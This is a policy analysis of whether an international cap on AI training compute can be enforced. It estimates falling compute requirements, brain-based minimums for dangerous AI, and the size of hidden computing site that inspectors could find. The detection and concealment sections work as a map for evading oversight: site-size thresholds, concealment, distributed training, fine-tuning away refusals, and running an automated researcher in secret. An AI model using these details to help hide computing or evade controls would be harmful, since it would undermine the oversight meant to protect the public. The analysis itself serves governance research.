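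Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data by training small models from scratch on combinations of training recipes from 2019 to 2025 and public text collections from the same years. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute requirement 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Their estimate is the most relevant one for a developer under a strict cap because their models had no stronger model to imitate. However, the runs were too small to capture some improvements that matter only in large models, and Patel and Han didn't test methods for generating artificial data.

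| What researchers compared | Annual fall in compute | Main weakness as a guide to a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | Omits training after the first phase |
| Capability on combined benchmarks | About 6-fold | Relies on 12 models to relate compute to capability |
| Least compute to repeat a benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Includes distillation and is sensitive to outliers |
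| Known inventions, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | Extrapolates from very small runs |
| Old and new recipes and data in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | Misses gains that appear only at scale |

A scale-dependent invention can still weaken a cap, because it saves the most compute on the most demanding capabilities. Suppose a new method cuts compute 10-fold for a model that would otherwise take 10^20 FLOP and 100-fold for one that would take 10^25. A dangerous capability that previously needed 10^25 FLOP would then need 10^23, which is below the ceiling in MIRI's draft. A regulator who tracked progress only through small models would see just the 10-fold saving and set the cap too high.

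### How much compute inventions have needed

A cap could also slow progress by making new methods harder to discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett examines how much compute researchers have needed to develop such methods. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each innovation, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware where he could.

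The inventors of the Transformer used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine whose eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. The innovation that used the most compute, training a model to predict several words at once, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Nine innovations took a negligible amount. Most of these are faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so the researchers didn't need to train a whole model to check that the result was correct.

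The table groups Barnett's entries by total compute. The last column shows how long the experiments would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that would not have to be registered under MIRI's draft, at the speed assumed in the draft.

| Compute for all reported experiments | Innovations | Example | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips | Little, if the hardware is large enough |
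| Up to 10^21 FLOP | 9 | Transformer | Under a day |
| 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP | 6 | Removal of duplicate lines from training text | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | 5 | Llama 3's scaling laws | One to ten weeks |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | 7 | DeepSeek's design for dividing a model into specialised parts | Ten weeks to two years |

Barnett then estimates that about half of these innovations would have been impossible if each research group could have used at most eight H100s. Limiting each group to the total compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP, would also have ruled out about half. He thinks both figures overstate the effect, because researchers could have run their chips for longer or designed experiments that needed less compute.

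Both of these limits are much stricter than a compute cap, which restricts the size of each model rather than the total amount of research. The experiments in each of the 36 papers used less than 10^24 FLOP in total, so the ban on larger runs in MIRI's draft would not have prevented any of them, though developers would have had to declare any single run above 10^22 FLOP.

The eight-chip limit also mostly rules out innovations that are of little use to someone with one small cluster. Most of the innovations that needed more hardware are ways to divide a large training run among many chips, which matter to a company with a huge data centre and perhaps to a violator who links many hidden sites. Many improvements to the model itself, such as better ways to represent the order of words, needed far less than eight H100s.

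Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute, the compute used to develop each one has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware about 2.1-fold. The price of computing fell more slowly, so cheaper chips don't fully explain the trend. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow progress. But researchers may use more compute mainly because they have it, and Barnett expects them to turn to smaller experiments and ideas that suit small systems if compute becomes scarce.

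His totals include only experiments that appeared in the papers, so they omit most failures. If each success followed ten failed attempts of the same size, an innovation that took 10^21 FLOP would need about eight days on 16 H100s, which is still a short project. The seven that used the most compute would each need more than two years. Counting failures therefore makes a hardware limit look more effective against the innovations that need the most compute, but the limit still wouldn't protect a cap from those that need little.

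### Confirming ideas at scale

An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 and says this happens to many innovations. Other ideas work in large models but fail in small ones. Training a model to reason at length, for example, would probably have been a waste of time at the scale of GPT-2. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

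The best reason to think that Barnett's catalogue understates the effect of a cap is that he counted only the compute in the paper that introduced each idea, whereas developers often confirmed its value later in much larger experiments. The Transformer took very little compute to invent, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of its advantage appears only at larger scales. If researchers can't run large experiments, they may abandon a valuable method because it looks mediocre in a small one. Scher (2026) adds in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that anyone who runs large tests in secret is easier to detect than someone with a small cluster.

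How much this helps depends on the level of the cap. Under MIRI's draft, developers could still test ideas in approved runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, about 77 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate the 352-fold saving. Developers would probably notice the value of an invention as important as the Transformer in runs well below that ceiling. A cap of 10^21 FLOP would hide much more from them, but it would also prohibit a lot of ordinary research.

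A violator may not need large tests. A company planning a run of 10^27 FLOP has to know that its methods will still work at that size, but someone planning a hidden run of 10^23 FLOP only has to know that they work at 10^23, and can find out from a few runs a tenth that size. The need for large tests therefore slows progress at the frontier more than it slows efforts to get the most out of a small cluster. It protects a cap only if researchers need large experiments to recognise the methods that would make a small run dangerous, which may be true, but no one has shown it.

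### How far a cap slows its own erosion

A cap would at first do little to slow the fall for capabilities that existing models already have. Developers could still distill those models, copy published methods and improve their data, so the requirement might keep falling tenfold a year or more until they had exhausted the easy improvements. For capabilities beyond every existing model, a rate of twofold to threefold a year seems more plausible, because developers would have no stronger model to distill and would make fewer discoveries that depend on scale. The estimates in the table support a figure in this range but can't establish it, because they all describe a field without a cap.

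A strict limit on research hardware would slow progress further. If it prevented half of all innovations, and those were as valuable as the other half, the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year would drop to its square root. A threefold annual fall would become 1.7-fold, and a tenfold fall would become 3.2-fold. Even this slowdown would require governments to limit every research group, including the companies that own most of the world's AI chips, to about eight H100s.

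Even 1.7-fold is much too fast for a cap meant to last for generations. The optimistic forecasts for such a cap hold only if algorithms and hidden hardware together improve by no more than about 7% a year. The lowest measured rate, from Patel and Han's small runs, is 57% a year for methods and data alone. Progress could be slower in a capped field, since well-funded companies produced many of the recipes that Patel and Han tested. It could be faster if AI systems took over the research.

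Better data accounts for most of the gains in those small runs, and a compute cap hardly restricts work on it, because filtering text and testing the result on small models both take far less compute than training a large model. The supply of good text does limit these gains. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve that text only so much. If artificial data can't replace web text, gains from better data will eventually slow with or without a cap.

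## How little compute a dangerous system might need

The compute needed for a dangerous system could keep falling for years without defeating a cap, provided it levels off above what a hidden site can supply. Every capability requires some minimum amount of compute, because every program has to do some arithmetic. A cap's enforceability depends on whether that minimum is above or below about 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s perform in two years. MIRI says nobody knows the minimum for a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher "or any other dangerous capability of note". The evidence is thin for all of them, though better for some.

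Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can do catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to develop a model that can, or be modified to do either. A model that helps a few people make a pathogen or attack a country's networks fits this definition. So does one that automates AI research, even if it couldn't hurt anyone directly. For weapons and hacking, researchers can examine what existing models do. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so estimates of how much compute one would need often start with the human brain.

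### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform any mental task a person can. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, relying most on a count of the signals that pass between nerve cells. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between these cells, and he estimated that a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and once a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the whole brain would take between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second.

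Neural networks can partly predict the signals that the retina sends to the brain, and scaling their computation up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. MIRI's draft assumes that one H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.

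These figures describe the speed needed to run a mind that has already learned what it knows, whereas a cap limits the total computation used in learning. Carlsmith's colleague Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. One of her six starting points is the lifetime anchor, which treats growing up as a training run. Epoch AI explains it as the computation a human brain performs by the time it matures. Thirty years contain about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, or roughly 10^9, so the total is:

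10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This figure equals the ceiling in MIRI's draft, which MIRI chose for other reasons. The uncertainty is large, because Carlsmith's main range comes to 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over thirty years. A cluster of 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and 200 years to perform 10^26.

### What the lifetime total leaves out

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the human brain learns general intelligence with about 10^24 operations. It would then be hard to argue that general intelligence requires far more compute than that. But the calculation doesn't show how to build such a learner, and it counts only operations after birth, when evolution has already designed the brain.

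Cotra's evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. According to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, she assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The total is about 10^41 FLOP. She gave this anchor a weight of 10%. Engineers can work more purposefully than natural selection, so they should need far less. How much less depends on how much of human intelligence comes from inherited design rather than learning after birth.

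Known training methods also seem to learn much less from each operation than a child does. Cotra's neural-network anchors assume methods like those of 2020. She estimates training compute by multiplying the compute needed for each second of the model's experience, the length of experience needed to tell whether an action worked, and the number of such episodes, which grows with model size. Her median is about 10^31 FLOP if the model gets feedback within seconds and about 10^38 FLOP if it has to wait for years.

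Even 10^31 operations is ten million times the lifetime total and would take a million H100s about 300 years. No existing model can have used that much, yet OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for hacking. Astra shows that a model can be dangerous with far less compute than Cotra estimated, though it doesn't refute her, because she was estimating the requirement for AI that transforms the world.

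The brain may also use more computation than intelligence requires. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this number is enough but not how few would do. Evolution had to build the brain from slow components, within limits on size and energy. Chess programs already play far better than people, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considers them much smaller than an insect's brain. Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got general intelligence to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thinks it might take a hundred or a thousand years.

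Memory operations are a limit as well as arithmetic. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts the computation of a thirty-year human "training run" at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, and says the brain also performs a similar number of memory operations. Graphics chips perform 100 to 1,000 times fewer memory operations than arithmetic ones, so a chip that matches the brain in FLOP could still fall well short of it in memory operations. The essay predicts that human-level AI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4 and that superintelligence will need far more; the lifetime total is only the compute for training one person.

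### Byrnes's case for a much cheaper learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the requirement could be hundreds of times lower than the lifetime total. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and make up for it with huge amounts of compute and engineering. His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out almost blank. The instructions for building the brain must fit in a small genome, and they changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people have used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets.

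In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes narrows Carlsmith's count to between 10^13 and 10^14 signals a second in the brain and allows one FLOP for each. He then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't have to simulate neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes would reduce the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100 to account for this, so he considers 10^14 FLOP per second more than enough. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

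Byrnes also expects one such card to be enough for training, with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, from that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so his learner would take about 2.5 × 10^21, too small a run for MIRI's draft to require a developer to report it. A card that performs 10^14 FLOP per second would finish the training in under ten months.

Much of this argument depends on the hundredfold reduction, which Byrnes says he is stating without justification. His count of signals without the reduction gives 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP over thirty years, which is more than a small cluster could perform in a day but less than MIRI's ceiling. The reduction lowers the total to between 10^20 and 10^21. Graphics cards also reach their rated speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, while the brain's signals are sparse and irregular, so a program modelled on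 the brain might run much more slowly than the rated speed implies.

A short recipe can also be very hard to find. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and none has produced a program that does what the cortex does. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where success would be extremely profitable, but replies that some proofs look simple once found. He guesses that AI of the kind he describes is 5 to 25 years away.

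If he is right, lowering the cap would hardly help. He expects that once the method became known, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks monitoring large data centres would then be only marginally useful. There might also be little warning, since he estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of work.

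A commenter on MIRI's post goes further and conjectures that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence, but gives no calculation. One H100 would perform that many operations in about 27 hours, and a human brain would take a little over a day at Carlsmith's central estimate. The commenter concludes that nobody could practically enforce a limit that low, so any plan should avoid depending on one.

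| Basis of the estimate | Training compute in FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter's conjecture for superintelligence | 10^20 | Under two hours |
| A thousandth of PaLM's compute, following Byrnes | 2.5 × 10^21 | Two days |
| Thirty years of a human brain, using Carlsmith's main range | 10^22 to 10^26 | One week to 200 years |
| Neural networks as of 2020, Cotra's medians | 10^31 to 10^38 | At least 20 million years |
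| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | Far longer than the age of the universe |

The argument from the brain is a good reason not to count on a minimum compute requirement that would keep a cap enforceable for a century. It is much weaker evidence about the next ten years, when the main obstacle to building a dangerous system with little compute is that nobody knows the algorithm. A cap might last until someone discovers it and fail soon afterwards.

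### What already runs on a gaming card

An AI system needs much less than general intelligence to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The protein model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, so a small hidden site can already train some narrow biological tools. General-purpose models that can hack or explain laboratory work have taken much more compute, but the amount of hardware needed to run a model with a given level of skill has been falling quickly.

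Epoch AI compared leading models with the best open-weight models that fit on one high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which sold for under $2,500. In data up to August 2025, the gaming-card models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in December 2024. Seven months later, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on such a card, scored 74%. By August 2025, a newer frontier model, GPT-5, had scored 85%.

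Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so these models may lag somewhat further behind the frontier in real use than their scores suggest. The lag is shorter when open-weight models of all sizes are counted. Epoch AI earlier put that lag at 5 to 22 months, and by May 2026 it estimated about four months. Anyone with a few professional chips can therefore get closer to the frontier than someone with one gaming card.

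The trend seems to have continued in 2026, though the evidence is weaker. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches GPT-4o on HumanEval, an old test of short programming problems. He calculates that the number of parameters needed for that score fell 450-fold in 23 months. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o, so his figure depends on a guess. HumanEval is also narrow and well known, and a model can match GPT-4o on it while being much worse at long or unfamiliar tasks.

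If the lag of 6 to 12 months also held for hacking, a gaming card could run a model as skilled as Astra sometime between March and September 2027. This is a rough extrapolation from general benchmarks, which may not reflect the ability to carry out a long attack. It also assumes that developers keep training and releasing models as they do now.

None of these results shows that someone could train such a model on a gaming card. The companies that make small models train them in data centres, often with the help of larger models. A cap could interrupt the supply of new small models by stopping the larger training runs, but it would not affect the ones people had already downloaded.

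### Starting from a finished model

Someone who has a capable model doesn't need to repeat the training that produced it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to MIRI. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need ten years to match that. But fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, or less than about five weeks on the same cluster. A more ambitious programme using 10 to 20% of the original compute, the share leading developers reportedly use after the first phase of training, would take one to two years.

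Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and it can also make the model more capable. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek trained a model of the same family and size to imitate its own reasoning model, R1, and the result scored 62%, according to Epoch AI's data. The gain depended on having a stronger model to imitate, but someone who only wants to bring a small model closer to the best public one can download that stronger model.

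MIRI's draft limits further training to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in ten weeks. A violator might need less compute than that to get what he wants.

Running a model for longer uses no training compute. A simple neural network performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that it produces, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week, enough in principle to generate about 150 billion tokens, or more than a thousand years of continuous speech. Chips generate text much less efficiently than they train models, but even a tenth of that output would be more than a century of speech. A user could use those tokens for long chains of reasoning, thousands of attempts at one problem, or many copies of the model working together.

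Generating more output helps most when a computer can check the answer, such as whether a software flaw gives access to a machine. It helps less with pathogens, because someone has to test each suggestion in a laboratory. It also doesn't provide knowledge that the model lacks and can't find.

Automated AI research might need little compute once the first capable system has been trained. MIRI thinks it plausible that AI systems will do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years, and notes that OpenAI plans to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The first such system will probably come from one of the largest training runs, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP might well prevent it if the cap took effect in time. Once the system existed, a few chips would be enough to run it. It would also need compute for experiments, but about half of the inventions in Barnett's catalogue required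 less than a day of computing on 16 H100s.

A hidden group with a copy of an automated researcher could use it to look for ways to train a superintelligence with less compute, perhaps including the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind. The compute needed for automated research therefore affects how much compute other dangerous systems would need. Barnett adds that companies have strong incentives to build automated researchers, and that the danger is less obvious than with a model that can directly help to make weapons.

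If a model already in circulation turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, a lower limit on new training runs wouldn't help. Inspectors would instead have to detect forbidden uses or verify that chips ran only approved models. Each year without a cap, stronger open-weight models enter circulation.

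## How small a computing site inspectors can find

The amount of compute a violator can use in secret depends on the largest site inspectors would overlook. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware and asked at what size each enforcement measure stops working. They start from the principle that someone must control any collection of hardware large enough to break an agreement.

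### Escape, acquisition and detection

Governments have to stop anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules, bring all new chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

As the compute requirement falls, more facilities need watching, so preventing escape becomes more expensive but not impossible. Inspectors know where the monitored chips are, and if they can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have power cut to the whole building. This applies only to specialised AI chips, because Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis.

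Preventing people from acquiring chips also continues to work well, because inspectors can track chips from the few factories that make them. Secret factories may become feasible once simpler chips are good enough for a dangerous system. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect a factory to be larger and easier to find than the computing site it supplies.

Detection is the first part of enforcement to fail, because a smaller site gives off weaker signals and looks like a larger number of ordinary buildings. If every new chip is tracked, inspectors only have to search for hardware that existed when the agreement began, but any large group of chips they miss could be used to break the cap immediately. Two of the eight proposals, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list no measures for finding hidden sites.

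### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that inspectors can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to find.

The estimate rests mainly on a 2025 study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre in his sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

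Four misses are weak evidence for a detection limit at 10 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might also have recognised a site with 5,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single public study can show that detection is possible at a given size, but not that smaller sites would escape it. Intelligence agencies may have better methods. Scher and colleagues expect a similar limit, but this is a judgement rather than the result of a second test.

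The limit on what inspectors can detect is also an amount of electricity, not a number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site would hold ten times as many H100-equivalents after about five years. The breaking point would then rise to 100,000 H100-equivalents, even if satellites still detected buildings as well as they do now.

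### Heat and electricity

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so its power use determines how much cooling equipment it needs. An H100 chip draws 700 watts by itself, and about 1.3 kilowatts (kW) including its share of the power used by the rest of the server.

| H100s | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary sites with similar equipment or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
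| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 16 | 21 kW | Nothing distinctive | Many small businesses |

Cooling towers are the best clue in a satellite image. Large ones are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and few buildings of that size have towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have them, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of large towers is therefore worth investigating.

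The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and the equipment for 100 looks like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as two home electric-car chargers. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too see only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse them access to its airspace.

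Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly changes between day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Inspectors could visit that many. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Millions of American businesses that aren't data centres use a similar amount of power.

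Even a site that draws a very large amount of power may not be a data centre. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 MW. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre. Utilities would also have to share their records, and a government running a secret project could forbid them to.

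Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations. They recommend combining several imperfect methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. This works well for large sites, where satellite images and electricity records can each narrow the search. But both signals depend on how much electricity a site uses, so both weaken as the site gets smaller.

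### Sales records, money and informants

Records of who bought chips don't depend on the size of the building that houses them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for just 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large data centres. Sales records are therefore better at showing who owns chips than where they are.

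Of the other 4.5 million chips, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 each. Part of the gap comes from smuggling, which Scher and colleagues estimate has brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

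Payments also become less conspicuous as sites shrink. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, 1,000 cost $31 million and 16 cost $500,000. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware, and that governments check customs data for imports that exceed what a region's declared sites need. A $500,000 order would stand out less than a $310 million order from a company with no declared data centre, because it could come from a university department.

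Informants can reveal a site that gives off no visible signal. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme in which people who report securities fraud receive between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. Three informants received $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of up to $58 billion a day in customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016.

A small site has fewer staff who might report it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports the site is then 87% with 200 staff, 39% with 50, and 5% with five. An employer may also prevent staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person.

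The table compares Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking points with the ratings that Scher and colleagues give each method for checking on another country. Sizes are in H100-equivalents.

| Method | Koopmanschap and Barten, without concealment | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Reliable from about 10,000; much weaker at 1,000; no distinctive sign at 100 | Very useful at 10,000, somewhat useful at 1,000 |
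| Aircraft and drones | Similar to satellites | Same rating as satellites |
| Electricity records | Load visible at 10,000 but not specific to AI; no distinctive sign at 1,000 | Very useful at 10,000, not at 1,000 |
| Network traffic and ground vibration | No estimate | Not rated |
| Sales records | No figure; less information about smaller sites | Very useful down to 16 |
| Informants | No figure; fewer staff at smaller sites | Very useful down to 16 |

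The high ratings for sales records at small sizes are questionable. Scher and colleagues rate the same records as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory for sites of 100 chips or fewer. Foreign inspectors might get only a sample of those records, so it is hard to see why they would do better.

Network traffic is a weak signal because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the site. Vibration sensors have to be close to a suspected building, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Anyone who walks into a large data centre can tell what it is, but inspectors first need a reason to go there.

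### Deliberate concealment

The estimate of 10,000 H100-equivalents assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors can't confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. The number of chips unaccounted for gives only a rough upper limit of around a million. Koopmanschap and Barten describe concealment as under-investigated and very uncertain.

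How easily inspectors can find a site depends as much on who is hiding it as on its size. A company has to deceive its own government, which can demand reports, obtain sales records, question technicians and search buildings, while a secret state project only has to deceive foreigners, who have far fewer powers. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They note that legal and political obstacles may stop inspectors before technical ones do.

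International inspectors could gain some of these powers by agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check a declared data centre's design, as they do at nuclear facilities, to help ensure that it has no hidden rooms full of undeclared chips. The paper also suggests using records from companies that supply specialised data-centre equipment, because a secret site would need this equipment as well as chips.

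Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about data centres in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think governments could verify compliance with data-centre rules within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their plan relies on states cooperating to install verification hardware, because satellites and spies reveal little about what another country's computers are doing. The hardware would mainly prevent escape, and it can't monitor a building that inspectors don't know about.

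### A legal limit of 16 chips

The 16-chip registration limit in MIRI's draft agreement is about 600 times smaller than Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking point. MIRI has conceded that inspectors probably can't monitor this limit reliably. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because lower limits would be even less feasible.

Sites between those two sizes can do a lot of computing. At the speed the draft assumes, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft's ceiling for any training run, in 12 days. A site with 10,000 could do so in a little over a day and perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, 300 times the ceiling. Inspectors therefore can't enforce this cap with satellites and electricity records alone, even on its first day and even if nobody deliberately hides a site. Enforcement depends on owners declaring their chips, on sales records and on informants.

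A higher cap would be easier to enforce. *A Narrow Path* (2025) would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, the speed of about 10,000 H100s. A site running at that speed would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. But the proposal would allow training runs a thousand times as large as MIRI's cap does, and nobody knows whether the resulting models would be safe.

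Scher and colleagues would search for the largest clusters first, since these hold most of the chips and could exceed the cap soonest. The search schedule closely follows how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the cap.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Target for finding all larger clusters | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
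| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

This schedule leaves almost no margin for better training methods. If the compute requirement falls to a third, a 100-chip cluster can complete an equivalent run in 39 days, long before inspectors expect to find it. The two-year target for the smallest clusters also conflicts with the draft, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips.

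### Deterrence below the detection limit

A ban can discourage violations that inspectors would probably miss in any single search. A violator has to stay hidden for the whole project, and every month brings another chance of exposure. If that chance is 3% a month, someone who needs two years to train a model on 16 chips has a 52% chance of being exposed before finishing. Many companies would not take that risk if exposure could shut them down and send their managers to prison.

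Deterrence weakens as runs get shorter. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, the chance of exposing the same project drops to 22% after one year of progress and to 8% after two. Governments could compensate with heavier penalties up to a point, but these would deter only people who have something to lose.

A low legal limit also gives people other than inspectors a reason to act. If clusters of 50 chips were legal, a technician who saw one in a warehouse would have nothing to report and the police would have no grounds to search. Under MIRI's draft, the owner has to explain why the cluster isn't registered, and nobody has to prove what the chips were computing. A lawful dealer can refuse a suspicious order for the same reason.

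States may be harder to deter, because a government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage might accept a high risk of sanctions. Scher and colleagues therefore also rely on deterrence by denial, which means convincing a government that a violation would fail because others would disable its chips first. Keeping declared chips in a few known facilities makes this threat credible for those chips, but not for chips at sites that others haven't found.

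A 52% chance of exposure is poor protection against a danger that needs to happen only once, though it would be high for many laws. Even if the threat of exposure deters nine out of ten potential violators, the tenth still has a 48% chance of finishing.

### Scattered hardware

A limit on the size of each site is less useful if a violator can combine several sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that large models can be trained on dispersed hardware, though at extra cost. The proposed responses therefore focus more on the chips and the people involved than on the buildings.

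Rahman rates a registry that verifies each chip's location as highly effective against groups without state backing. He gives a medium rating to a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per cluster, which MIRI's draft already contains. He also recommends rewarding and protecting informants, because a dispersed operation needs more staff and each additional site is another place where someone might talk. An informant programme can start immediately, without changing existing chips, and becomes more effective if other rules force a violator to use more sites.

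*Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise predicts that informants and records of who has held each chip will remain useful when developers divide their work among small clusters. Both measures avoid the main weakness of satellite surveillance, the need to recognise each site from the outside. They are still much less certain than an inspection of a known data centre.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, also propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and monitor how they use rented chips. The companies would need to share information, because each may see too little of a dispersed training run to recognise it. Kryś and colleagues say work on these checks is preliminary and progressing too slowly. They still expect export controls to matter, because dispersing a run doesn't reduce the total compute it needs, so a country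 with few AI chips can't overcome the shortage by spreading them out.

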